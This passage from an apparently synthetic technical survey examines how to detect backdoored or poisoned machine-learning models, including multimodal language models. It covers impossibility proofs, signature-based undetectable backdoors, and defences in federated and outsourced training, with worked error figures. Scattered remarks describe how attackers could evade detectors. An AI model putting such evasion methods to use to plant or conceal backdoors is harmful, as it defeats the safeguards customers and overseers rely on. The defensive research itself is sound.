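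Clean members can also make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when language models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. That model must have correctly disagreed with the vote on at least 6% of the questions, and each of those answers would raise its discrepancy count and make it look more suspicious.

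Choosing members from different developers may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer that gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although there was no publicly known link between them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

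*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If both error rates are 10%, the models share an error on 1% of false claims when ρ is zero and on 4.2% when it is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, reading each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one way of reading them, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation also fell, yet shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

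When only one member is backdoored, shared mistakes make it easier to find, because members that err together rarely disagree. If the baseline disagreement rate *p* is 0.02 instead of 0.10, a flip rate of 0.02 takes about 480 inputs to detect instead of 3,200. But members often resemble each other because they learned from the same data, and if that data was poisoned, they may agree on triggered inputs too.

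### Detection as a hypothesis test

The calculations so far concern a particular kind of fault, but Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, asked whether one detector could work against every possible backdoor. In their formulation, either all the training examples come from a clean distribution, or an attacker has replaced some of them with draws from a backdoor distribution. The two cases are equally likely, so guessing gives an error of 50%. The detector must identify which case applies and keep its error below some limit for every permitted pair of distributions.

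Pichler and colleagues prove their main result for a detector that has the training examples and the exact clean distribution. An ordinary detector has only the trained model and perhaps some additional clean data. If the better-informed detector fails, so does any detector with less information. They also assume that the clean and backdoor distributions are far apart, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − β. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no examples in common. They set β to 0.001 in their calculations.

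The proof uses an attacker who exploits the size of the data alphabet, the set of all values that a training example could take. Clean examples are equally likely to take any value in it. The attacker secretly picks a share β of the values and draws the poisoned examples only from those. The detector doesn't know which values the attacker picked, so the poisoned examples look clean until some values start to repeat. This is the birthday problem, in which a group of 23 people is already more likely than not to include two with the same birthday. For an alphabet of *A* values and a permitted error *a*, the detector needs at least roughly

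√(β*A* ln(1/(2*a*)))

training examples. With a million possible values and a permitted error of 10%, that is about 40.

Images have far larger alphabets. MNIST's handwritten digits are 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, which allows 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images. The detector would need at least 10⁹⁴² training examples, but MNIST has 70,000. Even for Adult, a table of census data, the minimum is over a billion. Of the datasets that Pichler and colleagues list, only Iris, a small table of flower measurements, has a minimum that is easy to meet. If the alphabet is infinite, no number of examples brings the guaranteed error below 50%.

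Detection is possible for very small alphabets. If the data can take ten values and a tenth of the examples are poisoned, another of their bounds implies that about 26,500 examples are enough for an error of around 10%.

These are worst-case results. Real photographs aren't random arrangements of pixels, and real attackers don't usually tailor an attack to one detector's blind spot. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific scenarios and conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the attacker or the data. They also prove that if the permitted distributions allow an algorithm to learn to recognise unfamiliar data, a detector with the training examples and enough clean data does almost as well as one that knows the backdoor distribution. They leave open which realistic attacks meet that condition.

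### Backdoors hidden by cryptography

Some backdoors are undetectable because finding them would take too much computation. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, built one from digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces valid signatures and a public key that checks them. The attacker adds a signature checker to an existing classifier. The checker reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. The attacker can activate the backdoor by making small changes to an input, such as changing the last digits of the amount on a loan application.

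Without the secret key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, a basic assumption of cryptography. This makes *e* effectively zero for any probes the tester can feasibly generate, even if the test ensemble includes the original classifier for comparison. A tester who reads the network's weights might still notice the checker, because this construction doesn't disguise it.

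Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that fix the network's first layer. The proofs cover two kinds of network with a single hidden layer: random Fourier features and networks that use the common ReLU activation function. The first proof holds if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second holds if it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected nodes in a random graph. Clean reference models don't help the tester, who could train such models alone, so an efficient comparison that exposed the backdoor would contradict the hardness assumption.

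The networks in these proofs are much simpler than most in use. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since extended undetectability to a class of deep networks, though for a different kind of backdoor.

Other defences don't require deciding whether the model has a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) describes one that tries to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. The defender collects several small samples of the suspect model's answers to random inputs and uses each sample to predict the model's answer to the new input. If most of the predictions differ from the model's actual answer, the defender flags the input. This works because a backdoor that affects very few inputs will be absent from most small samples.

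The defence requires the trigger to be random, since an attacker who could choose it freely could make detection impossible. It also requires the share of altered inputs to be small compared with 1/*d*, where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the functions in the model's class can be. Even when both conditions hold, the defence may require too much computation to be feasible. Christiano and colleagues prove that, under cryptographic assumptions about obfuscation (making a program's workings unreadable), no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits.

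*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) removes backdoors without finding them. Its example is a program that adds numbers but is wrong on 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, uses the program to compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then uses it to add the two results. Each input looks random, so the errors can't be concentrated on a particular sum, and a majority vote over many choices of *u* is almost always right. The same method works for a backdoored model if the true answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or have certain other simple structures. Tasks such as recognising traffic signs have no known structure of this kind.

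### What the tester has to know

Practical methods get around these limits by assuming that the tester knows more. Knowing the complete training recipe helps most, because a tester with the data, the algorithm and the random numbers can repeat the training and check whether the result matches. Pichler and colleagues' detector can't do this, because it has no access to the training set as it was before any tampering. The white-box backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues fail against this check, because the attacker can no longer choose the random numbers. The researchers suggest that the customer could supply those numbers and require proof that the provider ran the algorithm correctly, although producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training.

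Trusted reference models help less, because the detector in the impossibility theorem already knows the clean distribution and could train any number of clean models from it. Reference methods must also assume something about the attack, such as that the backdoor changes something they measure. Berta and colleagues acknowledge in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) that the range of possible backdoors is open-ended and that they could test only some of them. Their method also can't test a service built on the provider's private data.

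If most members are clean, the tester can suspect the minority when members disagree. This doesn't help if no probe makes them disagree, as with the signature-based backdoor.

Wrong assumptions about the training recipe can produce false alarms. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that flags a model if a statistic computed from its weights exceeds the highest value among a set of clean models. The detector's false-alarm rate was originally measured only on models trained with a single recipe. Two other clean models, trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

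## Experiments on ensembles that contain poisoned members

*DOBEL*, the method that gave test ensembles their name, uses specially crafted test ensembles and the magnitudes of feature vectors to separate benign models from malicious ones. A feature vector is a list of numbers that a model computes from an input before producing its answer, and its magnitude is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Unlike earlier defences, the method does not require sensitive training data. In the paper's experiments, it identified trojaned ensembles with 98.9% accuracy and took 0.024 milliseconds to judge an ensemble of 50 models.

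The abstract reports these figures but not how to build the test ensembles, or which datasets and triggers the experiments used. To judge the 98.9%, a reader would also need to know how many ensembles were tested. One mistake in 90 verdicts and ten in 900 both give an accuracy of about 98.9%, but the true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 94% in the first case and is unlikely to be below 98% in the second. The reader would need separate rates for missed detections and false alarms, because overall accuracy depends on what share of the tested ensembles were trojaned. Two other relevant details are how many members of each trojaned ensemble were backdoored, since one in 50 should be harder to find than 25 in 50, and whether accuracy changed with ensemble size. An attacker who knows the method might train a backdoor that keeps feature vectors at their usual magnitude, so the 98.9% would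 be stronger evidence if the experiments included such an attacker.

The timing probably covers only the final decision, because 0.024 milliseconds is too short to run 50 image networks of normal size on even one picture on ordinary hardware. *Detecting Backdoors Embedded in Ensembles* (2024), by Kim and Hahn at the same university, proposed an earlier detector. A Korean article from that university, *인공지능 모델 대상 백도어 공격을 응용한 저작권 보호 목적의 워터마킹 연구* (on using backdoors as watermarks), describes a detector for ensembles that is fast because it separates building the models from detecting the attack. If DOBEL works the same way, most of its computation happens before the timing starts.

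### How FedGT tests a group

FedGT, the federated-learning method described earlier, is much better documented. Xhemrishi and colleagues simulated 15 participants who jointly train an image classifier while some of them mislabel part of their data. The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and the malicious participants labelled their horse images as deer. The researchers set aside 100 images for the server's tests and divided the other 49,900 evenly among the participants.

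The server tests for malicious participants once, in the fifth of 30 training rounds, using the design of eight groups of four described earlier. For each group's merged model, it measures recall on horses, which is the share of the horses in the server's 100 images that the model recognises. It also reduces the final-layer weights that feed the "horse" output to one number, their position along the first principal component, which is the direction in which the eight groups differ most. These two numbers are the coordinates of a point that represents the group.

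Groups with the same number of malicious members tend to lie close together, so the server clusters the points with k-means. It tries one to five clusters, because a group of four can have zero to four malicious members. The server uses the silhouette score to decide whether there is more than one cluster, and the Dunn index to decide how many. It passes the groups in the cluster with the highest average recall and treats all other groups as positive.

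This procedure always passes at least one group as clean, so if all eight contain a malicious participant, the server passes the least damaged one. With five malicious participants, the design allows this to happen up to 20% of the time.

The validation set also has only 100 images, sampled at random from ten equal classes. About ten of them are horses, so misclassifying one horse lowers a group's recall by about ten percentage points. The experiment assumes that the server knows which class is under attack, although Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that the server could monitor recall for every class.

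The server then applies one of the two decoders described earlier. The count rule flags as many participants as are estimated to be malicious, while the threshold rule flags everyone whose odds are high enough. Training continues without the flagged participants.

### Results with 15 participants

Xhemrishi and colleagues mainly report attack accuracy, which here is the share of horse images in the test set that the final model classifies as deer. Without any attack it is about 4%, because the model sometimes makes this mistake anyway. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for one, three and five malicious participants. The last column is the model's accuracy on all ten classes.

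| Defence | Attack accuracy, 1 malicious | 3 malicious | 5 malicious | Overall accuracy, 5 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7% | 17.6% | 38.4% | 78.1% |
| Robust averaging | 5.4% | 11.1% | 25.2% | 79.7% |
| FedGT, count rule | 4.8% | 4.3% | 18.6% | 79.5% |
| FedGT, threshold rule | 4.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 76.5% |
| Culprits known and removed | 3.4% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 80.5% |

Robust averaging replaces the ordinary average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the participants' models. It reduces the influence of outliers but doesn't identify the participants who submitted them.

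Both FedGT rules work well with up to three malicious participants. With five, the count rule often fails because so few groups are clean that the server can't reliably estimate how many participants to flag. Its attack accuracy averaged 18.6% over five runs. The standard deviation was 7.9 points, compared with 1.2 points for the threshold rule.

The threshold rule keeps attack accuracy low but also reduces overall accuracy. With five malicious participants, overall accuracy is four points lower than if the server had known which ones were malicious, and 1.6 points lower than with no defence. This is probably because the rule also removes honest participants and their data.

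Attack accuracy is also an indirect measure of detection. With no defence, a single malicious participant among 15 raises it only from 4.1% to 5.7%, so a result of 5.3% is possible even if the server missed one of the five.

### How often the verdicts are wrong

The group tests gave the wrong result 5% of the time on MNIST, 9% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ISIC2019, a skin-lesion image dataset. If the errors were independent, all eight results would be right in 64%, 46% and 18% of test rounds, respectively.

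Decoding adds errors of its own. Xhemrishi and colleagues calculated the average of the missed-detection and false-alarm rates for the threshold rule, dividing both by the total number of participants. Multiplying that average by 30 gives the number of wrong verdicts among the 15 participants:

| Malicious participants | Average of the two rates | Wrong verdicts out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0 |
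| 2 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 4.5 |

With four or five malicious participants, the server's threshold rule makes about as many mistakes as flagging nobody would. Flagging nobody would leave every malicious participant in place, but the low attack accuracy suggests that most of the rule's mistakes are honest participants it removed.

These figures probably assume that the group tests are always right. The rate for one malicious participant stays at zero even when the error rate in the calculation is 20%, but eight results, a fifth of them wrong, don't contain enough information to reliably pick one participant out of 15.

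In the journal version, Xhemrishi and colleagues also measured the same average in their experiments, over different numbers of malicious participants. Converted in the same way, it is 2.6 wrong verdicts out of 15 on CIFAR-10 for the count rule and 4.1 for the threshold rule. They prefer the count rule by this measure, although the threshold rule does better against the attack itself. The choice depends on whether it is worse to keep a malicious model or to reject an honest one, and they weighted both mistakes equally in the experiments.

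### Honest members that look malicious

The error rate on ISIC2019 was high because the server flagged some honest participants. Xhemrishi and colleagues divided the images by the imaging system that produced them, so the participants had different amounts of data and different mixtures of diagnoses. The malicious participants labelled melanomas as moles, but some honest participants had such unusual data that their models also damaged the merged result.

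With five malicious participants, the threshold rule reduced attack accuracy to 17.7%, below the 20.0% achieved by removing exactly the malicious ones. But it also reduced balanced accuracy, the average recall over all diagnoses, from 61.0% to 54.9%. In the one run with no malicious participants, it lowered balanced accuracy from 63.3% to 60.7%. Someone who only wants a good joint model may accept losing a few unusual participants, but for a tester trying to find backdoored models, they are false alarms.

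The problem also occurs outside medical images. When the researchers distributed CIFAR-10's classes unevenly among the participants, both rules fell further short of the result obtained when the culprits are known. They attribute this to the test's assumption that honest participants behave alike. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2025), Jia, Fang and colleagues also found that defences applied during training often work poorly when data is very uneven or many participants are malicious.

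### More participants and more rounds

Xhemrishi and colleagues also tested 30 participants, six of them malicious, in 12 groups of six. The counting bound implies that 12 yes-or-no results can identify the exact set of six less than 1% of the time. The threshold rule still brought attack accuracy close to its level when the culprits are known, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and clearly outperformed robust averaging on CIFAR-10. The rule can work without finding the exact set because removing a few honest participants along with the culprits stops the attack just as well. The researchers plotted only attack accuracy for this experiment, so the loss in overall accuracy is unclear.

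Much larger populations would need a different decoder, because the number of states the exact decoder tracks can double with each additional group and reaches 4,096 with 12 groups. The researchers suggest approximate methods such as belief propagation for federations with thousands of participants.

A server can also gather more evidence by repeating the tests. Xhemrishi, Graell i Amat and Pejo (2025), in *Detect & Score*, ran the group tests in every round except the first of a 20-round training, and changed the groups each time. The malicious participants shifted all their labels by one class. The researchers measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged participants who are malicious with the share of malicious participants who are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1. The last row, added here for comparison, gives the score for flagging everyone.

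| CIFAR-10, 15 participants | 1 malicious | 3 malicious | 5 malicious | 7 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even data, best single round | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Even data, all rounds | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Uneven data, best single round | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Uneven data, all rounds | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Flagging everyone | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

When the data is evenly divided, repeating the tests with different groups nearly solves the problem, whereas repeating them with the same groups brought no improvement. This fits the theory, in which some sets of culprits produce identical results in one design but different results in another.

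Repeating the tests can average out random errors, but it helps much less with uneven data because a participant with unusual data looks unusual in every round. At five malicious participants, FedGT scores no better than a server that flags everyone, even after all the rounds. A simpler scoring method, Quality Inference, did better there, and its scores on the uneven data ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. It compares groups within and between rounds, and adds or subtracts a point for each member depending on which group improved the model more.

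Changing the groups also reduces participants' privacy. Late in training, a participant's model hardly changes between rounds, so the server could combine group results from different rounds to isolate smaller sets of participants than any single round would reveal.

### Label flipping and triggered backdoors

All these experiments used mislabelled data. A participant who labels horses as deer changes how the merged model classifies ordinary horses, so about ten horses in a validation set can be enough to expose the damage. A triggered backdoor can leave the classification of ordinary horses unchanged, so the same test could miss it.

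In the traffic-sign experiment described at the beginning, the yellow-square backdoor lowered accuracy on clean images by only 0.7 percentage points. Even a tester who knew the honest network's accuracy exactly would need more than 16,000 images for that difference to reach three standard deviations. The network with the flower trigger scored slightly higher than the honest one, so a test for lower accuracy would not have detected it with any number of images.

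FedGT's other measurement, the principal component of the final-layer weights, might still separate backdoored groups from clean ones. But the server decides which cluster is clean by comparing average recall. If recall is nearly the same in all groups, the server could cluster them correctly and still accept the backdoored cluster as clean.

The groups and the decoders don't depend on the kind of attack, so a tester could reuse both and would only have to change the test applied to each merged model. The same is true of *SMTFL*, which tests each group by measuring how its merged updates affect the joint model's performance. That test would miss a backdoor that leaves performance unchanged, unless the inputs used to measure performance include the trigger.

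### Pooled tests for triggered backdoors

*SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) instead measures the size of the merged updates. It divides participants into random groups and looks for groups whose merged parameters are unusually large. The server needs no trigger or validation images, and to protect privacy it has access to only the leading digits of each group's parameters.

The test relies on the scaling described earlier, in which an attacker multiplies a malicious update so that averaging doesn't dilute it. Suppose there are 100 participants in groups of ten, one attacker and a learning rate of 1, and every update has length 1 before scaling. The attacker has to multiply by 100. The sum of ten honest updates can't be longer than 10, but the sum for the attacker's group is at least 91, so the group is easy to spot. With ten attackers, each needs to multiply only by ten. If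 every group contained exactly one attacker, all the sums would be similarly inflated and no group would stand out. Zhang and colleagues therefore assign the groups at random and hide the assignment from the participants, so that attackers can't coordinate.

The server discards a suspicious group as a whole and doesn't find out which member was responsible. In experiments on CIFAR-10, this defense reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero in most cases when the share of attackers was fairly low.

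The method also depends on attackers scaling their updates. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (2025) distinguishes attackers who can change the training algorithm, and so can scale their updates, from weaker ones who can only alter their data. A weaker attacker's update needn't be unusually large. The test also wouldn't work on a finished model downloaded from a stranger, since whoever trained it didn't need to scale updates to overcome averaging.

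*Defending against Backdoor Attacks via Module Switching* (2025) describes a defence that builds new models by exchanging parts between several possibly backdoored ones. To choose the safest combination, it first looks for the attacker's target class, which is the class the backdoor leads to. For each class, it adjusts a random input until a model assigns the input to that class, and it does this with every original model and with a model that averages their weights. It then compares the final-layer features of this artificial input with those of a few clean images from other classes. Backdoored models give priority to the trigger's features, so the artificial input for the target class should lie unusually far from the clean images. The defence adds up these distances over all the models and picks the class with the largest total as the target.

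The procedure requires a few clean images but no knowledge of the trigger. Adding up the distances strengthens the signal if the members share a target class, but if three members have three different targets, the evidence is spread over three classes. The procedure also picks a class when every model is clean. That does little harm when repairing models, but a detector would need a threshold, and clean models can produce misleading signals. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) cites earlier research on inherent triggers, which are weaknesses in pre-trained models that work like backdoors although nobody planted them.

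### Planted triggers

In two methods from 2025 and 2026, a participant deliberately plants a backdoor, so its trigger is known. Both methods are meant to check whether the server merges the updates honestly, but they are also relevant to whether a backdoor survives merging.

In *Poison to Detect* (2025), a participant adds a known trigger, such as a small white patch in the corner of satellite images, to a small part of its own data and then tests the merged model. Honest merging should dilute the backdoor, so if the trigger still works, the server may have given that participant's update too much weight. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (2026) instead treats a working trigger as a good sign. In each round, one randomly chosen participant secretly plants a backdoor in its update, and if the merged model responds to the trigger, the participant concludes that the server included the update.

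Both results can hold if the methods plant backdoors of different strength. In the 2026 method, the backdoor is designed to be detectable immediately after merging and to disappear with further training. So no fixed group size makes a backdoor undetectable, because detection also depends on the attacker's method and on when the test is run. A backdoor that shows up in one round may be gone a few rounds later. Only one participant plants a backdoor in each round, so that the signals don't interfere.

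To calibrate a pooled test, a tester could add their own backdoored model to a group and check whether the test finds it. They could then measure how much dilution the test tolerates, but only for backdoors that resemble the planted one.

### Pooling training examples, and testing after an attack

A tester who has the training data can search it for poisoned examples instead of testing models for backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) estimates how a model's output changes when it is trained on different random subsets of the data, which gives each training example a weight for its influence on the output. The method uses these weights to calculate the strength of all candidate features at once, so the tester doesn't have to know which one is the trigger. It requires the kind of data access that DOBEL avoids.

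Jia, Fang and colleagues trace malicious participants after a poisoning attack rather than trying to stop them during training. By then, an investigator may have an input that activates the backdoor. If the server has kept the participants' updates, it could merge them in groups, as FedGT does, but measure the attack success rate on that input instead of recall on clean images.

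## Experiments that compare independently trained models

If a customer gives several providers the same data and training instructions, the clean models they return should behave similarly. A backdoored model should differ from them because it also had to learn the attacker's task.

Comparing models from different providers works only if the providers don't collude. It also can't expose poison in the customer's own data, because that poison would give every model the same backdoor.

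Counting disagreements between final answers, as in the voting theory, works only if some inputs contain the trigger. Comparing the models' class scores or internal activations can work with ordinary inputs alone, because learning a backdoor may slightly change how a model processes them.

### Two providers

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, compare models from two providers. Either model, both or neither may be backdoored. The method measures how similar the models are with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The customer sends the same inputs to both models and records the activations of one layer in a matrix *A*, with one row per input. From each matrix the customer computes

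*K* = *HAA*ᵀ*H*,

where *H* subtracts the averages. Each entry of *K* shows how similarly the model represents a pair of inputs. The similarity of the two models is then

CKA = tr(*K*₁*K*₂) / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*K*₂‖),

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the inputs in the same way. The layers can have different widths, because CKA compares relations between inputs and not individual activations. In the fourth layer of ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the value was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones.

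The customer next searches for a trigger. A candidate consists of a mask *m*, which selects pixels, and a pattern *p*, which supplies their new values, so an image *x* becomes

*x*′ = *m* ⊙ *p* + (1 − *m*) ⊙ *x*,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Using about 1,000 clean examples, an optimiser looks for a small trigger that pushes the suspect model towards a particular output and makes the two models' activations as different as possible. (The combined formula in the paper, as printed, would make them more similar, so it probably contains a sign error.)

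This search can also succeed on a clean model, because small adversarial patterns can fool a network that has no backdoor. To tell clean models from backdoored ones, the customer trains each model a little further on 10% of the clean data and tries the recovered trigger again. Fine-tuning tends to weaken a planted backdoor, so the method flags a model if the attack success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points. In a test on six kinds of model, the trigger search alone flagged 10% to 30% of clean models. Adding the fine-tuning step reduced this to zero without lowering the detection rate.

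The fine-tuning step also identifies which provider's model is backdoored, because it tests each model separately. CKA gives the same value whichever model comes first, so a low value shows only that the models differ. An attacker could try to evade the fine-tuning step with a backdoor that survives it, but Wang and colleagues assume that attackers don't know how the detection works.

The paper reports average gains over the best earlier methods of 5.4 percentage points for image classifiers, 1.6 for models that match images with text, and 11.9 for language models that accept images. Its tables give the same gains for the first two groups, to within rounding, but about 10.6 points for LLaVA, the main model in the third group.

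On LLaVA, the method detected 90% to 95% of backdoored models, compared with 80% to 85% for the best earlier method, and its false-alarm rates were 0% to 10%. On MiniGPT-4, another multimodal model, it detected 80% of backdoored models for one attack and 90% for another, although the paper's discussion claims 100% for every architecture. The LLaVA tests used only ten clean and ten backdoored models per attack, so one model can change a rate by ten percentage points.

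### Three or more providers

Comparison alone can point to a culprit only when there are at least three providers. With three, if one plants a backdoor, its model should be far from the other two, which should be close together. But if two providers collude, the honest provider's model is the outlier, and if two plant unrelated backdoors, all three models may be far apart.

Jia's replicated-training method uses more providers and doesn't need to search for a trigger. One provider does the full training run, and the customer downloads the model at regular intervals. For some randomly chosen intervals, the customer also sends the starting model and the instructions to the other providers and compares all the results. Because every provider starts from the same model and trains only briefly, random differences in data order or hardware have little time to make honest providers' results diverge.

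The comparison uses a distance measure called Zest. The customer masks random parts of some reference images and records each model's answers. For each model and image, the customer fits a linear model to the answers to show how much each part of the image affects the result. Each model's signature consists of the weights from all its linear fits, and Zest is the cosine distance between two signatures.

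The customer has to assume that at least *h* providers are honest. There are then at least *h*(*h* − 1)/2 distances between honest models, and these should all be similar. The customer sorts all the distances and finds the *h*(*h* − 1)/2 consecutive values with the smallest variance. A provider passes if *h* − 1 of its distances to the others could plausibly come from the same distribution as these values, according to a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

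In the main experiment, eight of 16 providers were honest and each of the others planted a different backdoor. The providers trained for 2,000 steps, about five passes through the data, starting halfway through a run of 200 passes. Over 15 experiments with different datasets and settings, the method caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one of 120 honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. The 99.6% mentioned earlier is the share of all 240 verdicts that were correct, although the abstract presents it as the share of malicious providers identified. The experiments reused a small set of attacks, so the 120 detections are weaker evidence than detections of 120 different backdoors would be.

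When the providers started from a randomly initialised model, accuracy fell to 74%, because the first few batches of data can make honestly trained models diverge. Jia argues that a backdoor planted this early would probably fade during later training. A learning rate ten times higher also increased the differences between honestly trained models and made them harder to identify.

Jia also tested attackers who knew the method. Attackers who lowered their learning rate could defeat a comparison of the models' weights but not one based on Zest. Training a model to imitate a clean one on Zest's reference images brought it closer to the clean models, but it remained farther from them than they were from one another. Zest works only for classifiers, so comparing models that generate text would require a different measure.

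### The number of honest providers

With eight to 22 providers, about six honest ones were enough for the method's accuracy to exceed 95%. Six out of 22 is 27%, so the honest providers don't have to be a majority. They are still the largest group whose models agree, because each malicious provider plants its own backdoor and the backdoored models also differ from one another.

The minimum of about six providers comes largely from the statistical test. For samples of *a* and *b* values, the smallest p-value that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can give is 2/C(*a* + *b*, *a*). Four honest providers give six distances between honest models, and the provider under test contributes three. The smallest possible p-value is then 0.024, which is above the method's threshold of 0.01, so the test can't flag any provider. With five honest providers, the smallest possible p-value falls to 0.002. For smaller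 groups, Jia replaced the test with an outlier rule, which made no errors with as few as five providers. But the rule's threshold came from the same experiments, so it may work less well elsewhere.

When two of three providers are honest, the customer has only one distance between honest models and can't tell how much such distances normally vary. Jia had each provider do the same job five times, which produced ten honest models and five backdoored ones. The method identified the malicious provider. The five backdoored models share a backdoor, so this setup is equivalent to having five colluding providers among 15. If there were as many colluding providers as honest ones, the method could make many errors.

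### The cost of replication

If the customer repeats *m* intervals of *k* steps at each of *n* − 1 additional providers, the extra training comes to *mk*(*n* − 1) steps. For a full run of *T* steps, the chance of checking any particular interval is *mk*/*T*. The extra training, measured in full runs, is therefore this chance times *n* − 1.

In one of Jia's examples, the training run has 45 intervals. Checking nine of them with 15 additional providers costs the customer as much as three more training runs, and checking all 45 costs as much as 15 more. If the customer checks nine intervals and the attacker tampers with only one, the customer has a 20% chance of checking it. If the attacker has to tamper with five intervals to keep the backdoor from fading, the chance of checking at least one rises to 69%.

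### Comparing federated participants

Comparing participants in federated learning requires no extra training, but their different data makes even honest models differ.

*Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) compares how the models separate a set of test inputs. The server sends 100 clean examples from each class to every participant's model and records the class scores. For each model, it calculates the cosine distance between the scores for every pair of examples and puts the results in a matrix. The distance between two models is 1 minus the correlation between their matrices.

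The server then calculates each participant's local outlier factor, which compares how closely other participants surround it with how closely they surround its nearest neighbours. The value is near 1 inside a dense group and higher for an outlier. The server removes participants with a value above 1.5 and repeats the calculation, because malicious participants can make one another look less unusual until some are removed. If the remaining models are still far apart, the server lowers the threshold. The method assumes that most participants are honest.

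The experiments used ten participants, five datasets and attacks at three different stages of training. The table converts the published scores into numbers of wrong verdicts, with 150 verdicts behind each figure:

| Malicious participants out of 10 | Wrong verdicts, similar data | Wrong verdicts, uneven data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

Neither the share of malicious participants nor the difference in data had much effect. Only one of the 16 errors was a missed detection. In another test with 20 participants, eight of them malicious, the attack success rate was about 4% with the method and 99.7% without a defence.

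These conditions favoured the detector in some ways. In the image experiments, malicious participants trained for ten passes through their data in each round and honest ones for five, so the longer training may explain some of the difference between their models. The data was also only mildly uneven. Zhang and colleagues divided it among the participants using a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.9. Lower values make the shares more uneven, and other researchers have tested values as low as 0.25.

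The method identified every participant correctly under two harder attacks. In one, attackers kept their weight updates close to the honest average. In the other, the trigger was an ordinary feature of the image, such as a car being green.

### Comparing suspected triggers

*Your Neighbors Know* (Biswas, Boutet and colleagues, 2026) tested Argus, a method for decentralised learning, under more uneven conditions. In decentralised learning, participants exchange models with a few neighbours instead of a central server. Each participant searches every model it receives for a possible trigger, using at most one image per class. If it finds a trigger that works on more than half of these images, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found. It rejects the model if enough of them, usually one, recovered a trigger of similar shape.

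Here several participants search the same model for a trigger, and their findings are compared. If the model is backdoored, the searches should lead to the same trigger. If it only looks suspicious because the sender has unusual data, the recovered patterns tend to look random and unrelated, because each search depends on the participant's own images.

The main experiments used 16 participants, two of them malicious, and gave each participant three neighbours. The table shows results on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum is an older defence that rejects the models farthest from the rest. The last column shows the results when participants reject every suspicious-looking model without asking anyone else.

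| Data (Dirichlet parameter) | Attack success, Multi-Krum | Attack success, Argus | Models rejected without asking neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 0.1% | 1.6% | 43.5% |
| Uneven (0.5) | 15.1% | 1.7% | 75.7% |
| Very uneven (0.25) | 17.8% | 6.9% | 82% |

When participants have similar data, measuring the distance between models is enough to find the backdoored ones. As the data becomes more uneven, honest models differ more from each other and Multi-Krum lets more of the backdoor through. Without confirmation from neighbours, participants reject most of the models they receive. On the very uneven data, asking neighbours reduced rejections to 14%, close to the share of models that were malicious.

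As with FedGT, a successful defence can still produce many false alarms. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters from different writers, Argus almost always kept the attack success rate near zero but rejected 27% to 40% of honest models. The accuracy of the participants' models barely fell.

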